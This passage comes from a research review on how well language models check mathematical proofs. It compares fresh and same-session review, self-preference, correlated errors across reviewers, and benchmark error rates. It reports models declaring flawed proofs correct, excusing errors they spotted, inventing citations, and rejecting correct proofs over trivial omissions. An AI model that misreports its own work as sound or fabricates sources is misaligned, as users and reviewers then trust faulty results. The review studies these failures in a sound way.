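The surviving result is that a fresh session beats a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Even this depends heavily on run 1, where the gap was 18.5 points. The gap was 2.5 points in run 2, and the two methods tied in run 3.

The conditions also differed in language as well as session history, since same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and fresh sessions wrote in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores. It is therefore unclear which condition the language difference favored. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that the conditions also differ in whether the reviewer can see the original request.

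Because its errors were planted, the experiment may understate the benefit of a fresh session. When a model makes a mistake in a proof, its session usually contains the reasoning that made the mistake look right, and a fresh session removes that reasoning. A planted error has no such reasoning behind it. This could be one reason why Khullar and colleagues, who had models judge code the models themselves had written, found a clearer difference. But a planted error may also be easier for a fresh instance to notice than one the model would make itself, in which case the experiment would overstate how well fresh review works.

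An even more basic limitation for proofs is that every piece contained five errors, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a reviewer rejects correct work. An F1 score for finding planted errors also doesn't give the rate at which a reviewer accepts flawed work.

Song also used the method on the paper itself. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including two places where the abstract and the tables disagreed. A later one found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references, which the earlier session had missed. There was no same-session review to compare these with. Citation errors matter for proofs too, since a proof may rely on a cited theorem that doesn't exist.

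### Evidence from proofs

The clearest finding on proofs is that models are too generous when they write a proof and assess it in one go. When Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked their proof-writing model to do this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, it tended to declare its proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. *QED* (2026) reports the same tendency when a single session both proves and verifies, and adds that separate calls to the same model still often missed subtle flaws.

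In Shao and colleagues' comparison, though, the verifier had been trained on proofs scored by experts, so it might have outperformed the proof writer in any session. They then trained the proof writer to assess its own proofs, rewarding it for admitting errors instead of claiming that a flawed proof was correct. After this training, when it used its own scores to choose the best of 32 attempts at a problem, the verifier rated the chosen proofs above average. Training may therefore be able to reduce the leniency, in which case a fresh session would matter less for models trained this way.

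A small olympiad test compares a model's first assessment with its assessment in a fresh session. In Lemmata's *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, a blogger gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the 12 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The blogger instructed the model to end with "A complete proof was not found" if it couldn't prove the statement rigorously. The blogger marked three solutions correct and nine incorrect. Gemini reported failure on only three of the nine and falsely accepted the other six.

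The blogger then pasted each of the nine solutions that Gemini had stood by into a fresh session and asked whether it was a largely complete proof or had significant gaps. Gemini accepted all three correct proofs and rejected four of the six wrong ones. In one case it accepted the proof's wrong final answer but still identified a flaw in the argument. Of the two proofs it wrongly accepted, one relied on citations that were apparently made up. In the other, Gemini identified the gap but judged it wasn't critical.

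The blogger had adjusted the method while working on these problems, so a second test used the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest with 12 problems. Gemini admitted failure on two and rejected its solutions to two more in fresh sessions. The blogger judged seven of the remaining eight solutions correct, but warned that the true number could be five. If the marking is right, fresh sessions across both tests rejected six of the nine wrong proofs that Gemini had originally presented as correct, and none of the ten correct ones.

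That is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh session. In the first round, Gemini had to solve a problem and report if it failed. In the second, it was given a finished solution and asked directly about gaps. The blogger didn't ask that question in the original session, where it might have worked equally well. The improvement also didn't carry over to another model. OpenAI's o3-mini-high gave six wrong olympiad solutions without reporting failure, and in fresh sessions it still accepted five of them.

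The blogger also tried six problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One attempted proof passed both rounds, although it relied on a theorem that the blogger couldn't find in the cited textbook. When the blogger asked whether the theorem was correct, Gemini gave the answer yes in another fresh session and no with web search turned on. Starting a new session didn't remove the error, presumably because it was in the model's weights, but outside information did.

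### What the history is good for

A session's history can help a model that is still looking for a proof. Kan and colleagues, whose Claude agent writes formal proofs in Coq, resume the same session whenever Coq rejects an attempt, up to 30 times per lemma. The model can see how its earlier attempts failed, so it avoids repeating them. But they reset the session after at most six lemmas, because a long history dilutes the relevant material. They also start a fresh session for the agent that tidies up accepted proofs, to keep it independent of the earlier work.

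A fresh instance can miss problems that the session history would reveal. Suppose a user asks for a proof that every finite graph has some property, and the model proves it only for connected graphs and rewrites the statement to match. A fresh instance that receives only the finished text can't tell that the statement changed, because the proof is correct for the new one. The original session still contains the request, so a reviewer there could notice the change. The simplest remedy is to paste the user's exact statement into the fresh session.

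Song found no sign that seeing the request helps in general. Fresh sessions scored 23.8% with the request and 28.6% without it, a difference that wasn't quite significant (p = 0.057). But Song's categories of planted error didn't include departures from the request, so the experiment wasn't designed to show the benefit.

The history may also contain doubts that the final proof leaves out. On one Putnam problem, Gemini replaced a sum with an integral and reached the right answer, but its reasoning ended with a comment that seemed to acknowledge the argument wasn't quite rigorous. The fresh session saw only the written solution and accepted it. Seeing the reasoning would probably have made this review stricter, since the blogger presumes the fresh session would have picked up on the comment.

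### How much of the gain has anyone shown?

There is reasonable evidence that a separate review catches errors that a model misses when it writes and assesses a proof in one go. The olympiad test is small, but its results agree with what Feng and colleagues observed on a larger scale. This evidence does not show that the review must happen in a new session, because the improvement could come from looking twice or from asking a more direct question.

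In a controlled test, one model would write proofs of unfamiliar statements, including any mistakes it makes naturally, and experts would grade the proofs. The model would then review each proof either in the original session or in a new one, with the same request, the exact statement and the same allowance for reasoning. The researchers would count false acceptances and false rejections in each type of session.

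A useful third condition would give the new session the whole original transcript as pasted text. If that reviewer is as lenient as the one in the original session, the transcript's content is probably causing the leniency. If it is as strict as a reviewer that sees only the proof, the leniency more likely comes from the proof appearing as the model's own earlier turn, and users could safely give a fresh reviewer much more background.

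## Does a second copy of a model make the same mistakes as the first?

A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't have the transcript, but it still has the weights that produced the proof. It might therefore give the proof higher marks than an equally good one by another model. It might also miss the same errors the writer missed.

Favouritism raises the marks of good and bad proofs alike, so a user could offset it by raising the pass mark. A shared blind spot affects only flawed proofs, and a higher pass mark doesn't help if the reviewer sees no flaw. Some models are also lenient with everyone's proofs, so researchers have to compare a model's verdicts on its own work with its verdicts on other models' work before they can attribute its leniency to favouritism or a shared blind spot.

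### Does the reviewer favour its own proofs?

In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues looked for favouritism in the marking of university-level proofs. Five models attempted 272 problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven models then marked the same proofs.

A model could give its own family high marks simply because that family writes good proofs, so the researchers fitted a regression that allows for quality. In simplified form, it is

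$$\text{model's mark} = \beta \times \text{experts' mark} + \text{marker's usual leniency} + \delta \times \text{same family} + \text{adjustment for the proof}.$$

"Same family" is 1 if the marker and the writer belong to the same series of models, such as Claude, and 0 otherwise. $\delta$ is the bonus that a family gives its own proofs. It was +0.0332 for Gemini, −0.0024 for Claude, −0.0086 for GPT and −0.0141 for DeepSeek. Even Gemini's bonus is only a third of the smallest gap between two possible marks. General leniency was a much bigger problem. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable marker, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed.

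These results are good evidence against strong favouritism, but they mostly don't test a second copy of the writer, because only Gemini 3.0 Pro marked its own proofs. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, marked proofs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.2 Pro marked proofs by two older OpenAI models. Gemini was also the only family with a positive bonus.

The regression also averages over good and bad proofs, so it can't show whether the bonus came entirely from the bad ones. Experts passed 86.4% of Gemini's proofs, which means an error that Gemini misses both when writing and when marking would barely affect its average. If the whole bonus came from the 13.6% that failed, it would be about 0.24 per failed proof, enough to lift a mark of 0.75 above the pass mark of 0.9.

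Results outside mathematics are mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) surveys the research and finds that estimates of self-preference shrink once researchers control for quality. In one experiment it describes, 20 models judged pairs of equally good texts, and eight favoured their own while nine favoured the other model's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a small same-family preference, of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, in all four families it tested.

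An average near zero can also hide large biases in opposite directions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for judgments of health answers, where some models favoured themselves, others marked themselves down, and the biases cancelled out. Gonzalez and colleagues largely avoid this problem by reporting each family separately.

In another experiment in the survey, labelling a text as the judge's own was enough to change the scores the judge gave it. A user can avoid this by not telling the fresh instance who wrote the proof.

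### Does it miss its own errors?

To detect a shared blind spot, researchers need to consider wrong answers alone and test whether a model accepts its own more often than it accepts those from other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) does this for questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had given them. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the models were and how easy the errors were to accept.

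All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. For example, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1 to 4) would accept about 37% of its own at the low end of that range and 68% at the high end. The design is very close to fresh-session review, but the task differs from checking a proof. A model that misreads a scan may well misread it the same way next time, whereas a slip in a calculation might not recur.

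Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested problems with checkable answers, including school and competition mathematics but no proofs. They measured how much a reviewer improves on the writer:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{share of accepted solutions that are correct} - \text{share of all solutions that are correct}.$$

If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions the reviewer accepts are correct, the reviewer's gain is 15 points. A reviewer that accepts everything has a gain of zero. Gains were smallest when models reviewed their own solutions, somewhat larger when they reviewed solutions from other models in their family, and largest when they reviewed solutions from other families.

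Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

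If this is right, most errors in a finished proof are ones the model's own checking has already missed, and a fresh instance will probably check in much the same way. This would also fit Tsui's finding that small models rarely corrected their own real mistakes, even when they appeared in the user's message.

The evidence from proofs is limited. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The experts marked 780 steps as incorrect. Gemini caught the fewest errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. This could reflect a blind spot shared by copies of Gemini, or Gemini's errors may just be harder to see. Without the comparison with GPT-5, we might wrongly blame the shared weights for errors that any reviewer would miss.

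### How correlation weakens a second review

Suppose that two reviewers each accept a wrong proof with probability $a$. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability $a^2$. To allow for dependence, let $X$ be 1 if the first review accepts the wrong proof and 0 if it doesn't, and define $Y$ in the same way for the second. The probability that both accept is the average of $XY$, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation $r$ times the two standard deviations, each of which is $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. Therefore

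$$P(\text{both accept}) = a^2 + r\,a(1-a).$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, this is $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$. Two reviews let through 12% of wrong proofs, three times the 4% expected if the reviews were independent. If $r$ is 1, the figure is 20%, the same as with one review.

Even reviewers with nothing in common make correlated mistakes, because most reviewers catch a glaring error and many miss a subtle one. The correlation for two copies should therefore be compared with the correlation for two different models. None of these studies measured the correlation for two copies reviewing proofs. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models judged labels for products in online shops, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. At $a = 0.2$, a same-family pair would let through 12.5% of errors and a mixed pair 9.4%.

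Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for reviewers with different error rates $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = a_1 a_2 + r\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)\,a_2(1-a_2)}.$$

One study tested 15 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on short true-or-false claims. The main comparison used a probe, a simple classifier that extracts each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

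The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Lowering $r$ shrinks only the second term, and a less accurate second reviewer increases the first. For example, two reviewers that each accept 20% of wrong proofs, with a correlation of 0.36, will both accept 9.8% of them. Replacing one with a less similar reviewer that accepts 30% might lower the correlation to 0.26, but the pair would then both accept 10.8%. A different model is therefore a poor choice of second reviewer if it is much weaker than the first.

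This study may understate the advantage of a different model over a second copy, because every pair consisted of two different models. Two copies of one model may share more errors than two models from the same family. The models also judged each claim without reasoning first, which is very different from working through a proof.

### Reviews by a different model

Song's follow-up to the Cross-Context Review experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compares repeated reviews by one model with reviews by different models. It reuses that experiment's 30 pieces of work, none of them proofs, and adds GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewers alongside Claude. There were 900 review sessions.

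Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number that at least one found:

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude, two fresh sessions | 52% |
| Claude, two same-session reviews | 62% |
| Claude, one fresh and one same-session | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, two sessions | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sessions | 55% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, both fresh | 46% |
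| Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both fresh | 37% |

In the third row, a fresh Claude review and a same-session Claude review overlapped about as much as two reviews of the same kind. Starting a new session therefore seems to have had little effect on which errors the reviewer found, while changing the model had more. This is only suggestive, because overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds.

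Two different models should then find more errors together than two copies of the same model. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple tests). But nobody checked the scoring program by hand, and both percentages are the highest for their kind of pair. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%.

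The gain could also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from using two different models. GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors in the run that Song used for this comparison, while Claude's three fresh runs matched 56, 37 and 29. Song therefore compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, on the 29 pieces where every review succeeded. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.184). On this evidence, someone running two reviews might do about as well by using the strongest outside model for both.

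Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. In the main comparison, 65 of the 150 errors (43%) got past both models, compared with about 36% expected if their misses were independent. Putting these numbers into the general formula, with missed errors in place of accepted proofs, gives a correlation of about 0.31. Song also cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that larger and more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If that trend continues, switching to another company's model will help less over time.

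Outside reviewers also raise false alarms. Song attributes 9.4% of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, although the program that classified them only searched for keywords. In most of these cases, the reviewer said that a real tool or feature didn't exist. An outside reviewer could similarly reject a correct proof because it cites a theorem published after the reviewer was trained. The user can guard against this by pasting in the theorem and its source.

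### Asking the same model many times

If one fresh review is cheap, a user might ask for ten and count the votes. When votes have an average correlation $r$, a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $n$ of them are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

*SynthAVE* finds that 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.18 for nine judges on a different labelling task. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, when independence would predict almost none. As the number of judges grows, the number of independent votes they are worth approaches $1/r$, where $r$ is their average correlation. If copies of a model have a correlation of 0.5, adding more copies can never make them worth more than two independent votes.

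That formula concerns the reliability of an average, while a user checking a proof often wants to know whether any reviewer will catch the flaw. A simple model treats some flaws as completely invisible to every copy. Let $s$ be the share of flawed proofs with such a flaw, and let $b$ be the chance that one review misses a visible flaw. If the reviews are otherwise independent and the user accepts a proof only when all $n$ reviews accept it, the share of flawed proofs that get through is

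$$s + (1-s)\,b^n.$$

For $s = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, a single review lets through $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$, or 37%. More reviews help quickly at first and then hardly at all:

| Reviews | Flawed proofs accepted by all | Same, if errors were fully independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 18% | 14% |
| 3 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.7% |

The invisible flaws make little difference after two reviews, and the correlation between the two is only about 0.19. After five reviews, the chance that a flawed proof has passed every one is about 15 times what independence would predict. A long run of acceptances may therefore be weak evidence that a proof is correct, even when the correlation between pairs of reviews is small.

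Extra reviews also make it more likely that a correct proof will be rejected at least once. If each review independently has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, five reviews will produce at least one rejection for 23% of correct proofs. Flaws also vary in how likely a copy is to catch them. A copy might catch a certain error only once in 50 attempts, so a very large number of reviews would eventually find it.

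Majority voting is a weaker check than requiring every review to accept the proof. If a model misses a particular flaw 60% of the time, the majority of three independent reviews will miss it 65% of the time, because voting makes the model's more common result even more likely. If the user rejects the proof after any single objection, all three reviews must miss the flaw for the proof to be accepted, which happens 22% of the time.

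For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experts marked the 48 results from 0 to 7. Gemini 3 Pro then marked each solution using a correct solution and a marking scheme. A single attempt matched the experts' mark exactly 36.2% of the time, and the most common mark from 16 attempts did so 34.0% of the time. The gap is about one solution, so using 16 attempts instead of one made the marking neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

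The reason is that Gemini's errors were mostly in one direction. It gave about 1.4 marks too many on average with either method, and all 16 votes agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions. In one case the experts gave 5 and Gemini gave 7 every time, even though one of its attempts found the relevant algebra error and treated it as a typing mistake. In Lemmata's olympiad test, Gemini likewise found a gap in a wrong proof but judged it not critical. Copies of a model can therefore share a tendency to excuse errors they find, as well as a tendency to miss them.

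This result is less discouraging because the researchers set the models' randomness very low, which makes repeated votes more alike than they would be in an ordinary chat, and because majority voting agreed with the experts slightly better than a single attempt did across all the models they tested.

In a roughly analogous study of image reading, *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) found that a second run of GPT-6.1 exposed 17% of the first run's misses, while a cheaper, different model exposed 61%, though it also flagged more items. They describe each object as having a persistent tendency to be missed, a weaker form of the invisible flaws discussed above. Reading an image is too unlike checking a proof for these percentages to carry over.

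Ospanov and colleagues made Gemini's marking more accurate by having it argue separately for each of the eight possible marks, then judge which argument held up best against the solution. The excess fell from about 1.4 marks to 0.3, and the share of exact marks rose to 44.7%. The weights were the same throughout, so Gemini was able to recognise some errors that it had missed in 16 ordinary votes. The share $s$ therefore depends on what the user asks the copies to do and on their shared weights. Rewording the request may not be enough, since a new prompt added little in *SynthAVE* compared with a new family of models. Ospanov and colleagues' method also needs a correct solution to compare against, which nobody has for a new theorem.

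## How often do models judge proofs correctly?

The most relevant tests for a new theorem show the model only the problem and the proof. Research groups published several in 2026, with very different results. GPT-5.2, for example, accepted 5% of the wrong proofs in one collection and 35% in another. Knowing how the researchers chose and labelled the proofs helps explain such figures.

### How researchers build a benchmark

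A proof-checking benchmark compares a model's verdicts on a collection of proofs with those of experts. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a contest for university students. Several models wrote proofs, and a smaller model reviewed each proof several times. The researchers dropped the proofs that the smaller model found easy to judge and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the 888 proofs that remained.

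Because of this filter, the benchmark should contain few proofs that are obviously right or wrong, so a model's error rates are probably higher on it than on ordinary university-level proofs.

The experts considered each proof as a whole and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. One proof was meant to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. The argument is that a shortest curve must have the same curvature everywhere, which makes it a circle, so the circle is the shortest curve. The experts marked this conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number: if $N$ is the largest, then $N^2$ can't exceed $N$, so $N$ must be 1. The experts marked an earlier sign mix-up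 as recoverable.

Kong and colleagues count a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind. Passing an otherwise sound proof with one harmless sign error therefore counts as a false acceptance on this benchmark, although many mathematicians would pass it.

Experts also disagree with one another. Two experts marked the 48 olympiad solutions in Ospanov and colleagues' collection from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark 85% of the time. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% for competitions where markers only mark solutions right or wrong. A model that disagrees with the labels on one proof in ten may therefore be no worse than another expert.

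Some researchers give the reviewer a correct solution, known as a reference solution, and a marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues tested models with and without this help. They measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The help raised the models' agreement by 0.06 on average. Without it, the best model reached only 0.53, compared with 0.76 between the two experts. A reviewer without a reference solution more or less has to solve the problem itself. (A few small models did worse with the reference solution, because they couldn't follow it and made things up.)

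In these benchmarks, as in a fresh-session review, the reviewer sees the finished proof but not the session that produced it. But most of the proofs come from other models, so the benchmarks are closer to cross-model review. If the shared blind spots measured on other tasks also affect proofs, a fresh instance would do somewhat worse on proofs by its own model.

### Two error rates

Kong and colleagues asked each model for four reviews of every proof, without a reference solution, and averaged the results. These are the error rates for nine of their eleven entries, counting only whether the verdict was right:

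| Reviewer | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.9% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

The models near the bottom accept more wrong proofs, and most of them reject fewer correct ones, so much of the difference between models is in how strict they are. Some of it is skill, since GPT-5.5 makes fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5.2. All of these models predate September 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

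A single accuracy figure hides this trade-off. If a share $c$ of the proofs is correct, and a reviewer has false acceptance rate $A$ and false rejection rate $R$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,(1 - R) + (1 - c)(1 - A).$$

When half the proofs are correct, GPT-5.5 gives the right verdict on 76% of all proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 67%. When 90% are correct, Claude is ahead by 91% to 78%. When only 10% are correct, GPT-5.5 is ahead by 74% to 44%. Accuracy changes because the mix of proofs changes, while each model's error rates on correct and incorrect proofs stay the same.

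In the last case, a reviewer that rejected everything would be 90% accurate, beating both models. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* and suggest comparing how many wrong proofs each reviewer rejects at the same false rejection rate. They chose GPT-5-mini as a reviewer because it is fairly weak. With false rejections held to 5%, its repeated votes rejected 58% of wrong proofs in a set of undergraduate contest problems and 43% in a research-level set.

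Another solution is balanced accuracy, the average of the reviewer's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on wrong ones. It doesn't depend on the mix of proofs, but it still hides the trade-off between accepting wrong proofs and rejecting correct ones. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B score within two points of each other, although Qwen accepts about a third more of the wrong proofs and rejects half as many of the correct ones. Someone deciding whether to rely on a lemma would probably prefer GLM, while someone who needs to avoid rejecting a correct proof would prefer Qwen.

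### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues also had another model compare each reviewer's objections with the experts' notes. A rejection scored 1 if the objections fully matched, 0.75 if they included the fatal error but missed lesser ones or added a few false ones, and 0.5 if they matched poorly. Scores on wrong proofs averaged 12.3 points lower than when only verdicts counted.

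The average credit per rejection, which is the second score divided by the first, is about 0.75 for GPT-5.5 and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude missed many more wrong proofs than GPT-5.5, so its acceptances deserve less trust. But when it did object, its reasons were usually close to the experts', so its objections deserve more attention than GPT-5.5's.

### Why models reject correct proofs

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to what they call over-strict penalisation. The model treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. In their example, a reviewer rejects a valid stability argument because it uses a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation.

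The second category is interpretation mismatch, in which the reviewer rejects a proof for using a different but equivalent version of a definition. For example, the Borel sets, a standard family of subsets of the real line, can be built from open intervals or from closed ones. A reviewer that uses the open-interval definition may reject a valid proof that starts from closed intervals. GPT-5.5 made no errors of this kind, but they accounted for 5 of the 17 wrong rejections by the small model Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

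When a strong model rejects a proof, the written version may therefore be missing a step, even if the proof is sound. The author can often fix this by writing out the step.

Strictness seems to be a bigger problem in advanced mathematics. On 91 proofs of the benchmark's doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 rejected 47% of the correct ones, compared with 21% across the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 still rejected fewer than 4%. One plausible reason for the higher rejection rate is that advanced proofs leave out more steps, so a reviewer that objects to every omission rejects more of them.

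### Which errors get past them

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 wrong proofs. The largest group, 51, asserted an intermediate result without the argument it needed. Another 15 contained a calculation error, and 14 left out a case or a necessary step. In 11 the writer had misread the problem, and another 11 cited the wrong earlier step for a statement that was otherwise right. These wrong citations are probably harmless slips, which count against GPT-5.5 only because the labelling rule is strict.

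GPT-5.5 fails in different ways when it writes proofs itself. Of its 94 failed proofs, 27 went wrong because it misjudged what to prove, for example by trying to refute a true statement, and only one was incomplete. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model that avoids an error when writing may still miss it when reviewing. That seems right, though the comparison is loose because GPT-5.5 reviewed proofs from a range of models, with the kinds of errors those models make.

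Models that write better proofs tend to catch more wrong ones. On the 31 doctoral-level problems used in both the writing and reviewing tests, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.78. But better writers also tended to reject more correct proofs (the correlation with accepting them was −0.49), so skill at writing proofs hardly predicted overall skill at reviewing them.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that model reviewers come to accept wrong proofs, illustrated with gpt-oss-120b. In the first, the reviewer repeats the flawed reasoning and accepts it. In the second, it identifies a missing argument, supplies its own, and judges the proof as if it had contained that argument. Human readers do this too when they fill in a gap without noticing how much work they did. The theorem may be true, and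 the reviewer may even have proved it, but the written proof is still incomplete.

### The same proof, reviewed three times

Naik and colleagues tested six models as reviewers on three collections of olympiad-level proofs, which were written by models and marked by people. The reviewers saw no reference solution or marking scheme. Two of the collections had marks from 0 to 7, and in these a proof counted as correct only if it had full marks.

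Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models scored lower almost entirely because they accepted more wrong proofs. On average, the share of wrong proofs they accepted was 13.3 percentage points higher than for the two leading models, while the share of correct proofs they rejected was only 1.1 points higher.

On the collection called IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 proofs, GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting accepted 5% of the wrong proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low setting accepted 14%. Both rejected at least 14% of the correct ones. (The paper also calls 0.14 "well below" 0.05, which is presumably a slip in the wording.)

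This 5% is much lower than the 35% that Kong and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. Olympiad problems need little background knowledge, whereas Kong and colleagues used university mathematics and deliberately kept the proofs that are hard to judge. The prompts also differed, which can matter a lot. When Naik and colleagues told models to check proofs strictly, step by step, most models accepted almost no incorrect proofs, but they also rejected many more correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. An error rate therefore depends on the prompt and the set of proofs as well as the model, and it may not apply to a user's own proof.

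Naik and colleagues also ran every review three times and measured self-consistency, the share of proofs for which all three verdicts agreed. Small models were up to 25 percentage points less consistent than the leading ones, and every model became more consistent when it reasoned for longer. On one collection, Qwen3.5-35B gave three matching verdicts for 76.8% of proofs. A model would get the same score if it always gave the same verdict on 69% of the proofs and tossed a coin for the other 31%, since three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time.

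A consistent reviewer can still be wrong. Gemini gave one olympiad solution the same inflated mark in all 16 of its votes. But if two fresh instances of a model return different verdicts given the same prompt, the user learns that the model can't settle the question reliably, which a single verdict wouldn't show.

### Lenient marking by subject

Gonzalez and colleagues gave their seven reviewing models a marking scheme for each university-level problem, but many of the models were still lenient. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38%.

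DeepSeek-V3 seemed the best calibrated because its errors partly cancelled out, leaving it with a pass rate of 72.2%, close to the experts' 67.7%. It rejected 12.3% of the good proofs, which lowered its pass rate by 8.3 percentage points, and accepted 39.6% of the bad ones, which raised it by 12.8. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 Pro, which passed 74.1% of all proofs, rejected about 9% of the good ones.

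This also affects how to read the results of Jenne and colleagues, who tested GPT models on random conjectures and found that 84% of attempts passed review. They warn against treating that figure as a rate of solved problems. If the reviewer had the error rates that Kong and colleagues' benchmark found for Claude Opus 4.8, it would pass 84% of a batch in which only 64% of the attempts were correct. A reviewer with GPT-5.5's error rates could never pass 84%, because it accepts only 79% of correct proofs. We can't work out how many attempts were correct without knowing the reviewer's error rates on them.

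Leniency also varied by subject. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, which applies calculus to complex numbers, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 below the experts.

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models reward combinatorial arguments that only look rigorous. They think that in complex analysis, experts accept unstated steps in standard calculations, while models require every step. This resembles Kong and colleagues' finding that models penalise proofs too strictly.

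Part of the pattern may come from the proofs rather than the reviewers. Models write much worse proofs in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only 27.3% of problems, than in complex analysis, where the best models rarely fail. Low marks have more room to rise than marks near 1, which can hardly change except by falling, so a reviewer that was equally lenient in every subject would still inflate marks most in combinatorics. Separate false acceptance and false rejection rates for each subject would show how much of the pattern comes from the reviewers.

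Some models' marks also seem to depend on how a proof looks. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), while GPT-5.2 Pro didn't. When GPT-5.2 Pro was given a stricter marking scheme, which penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, the correlation between its marks and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

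### Errors in published mathematics

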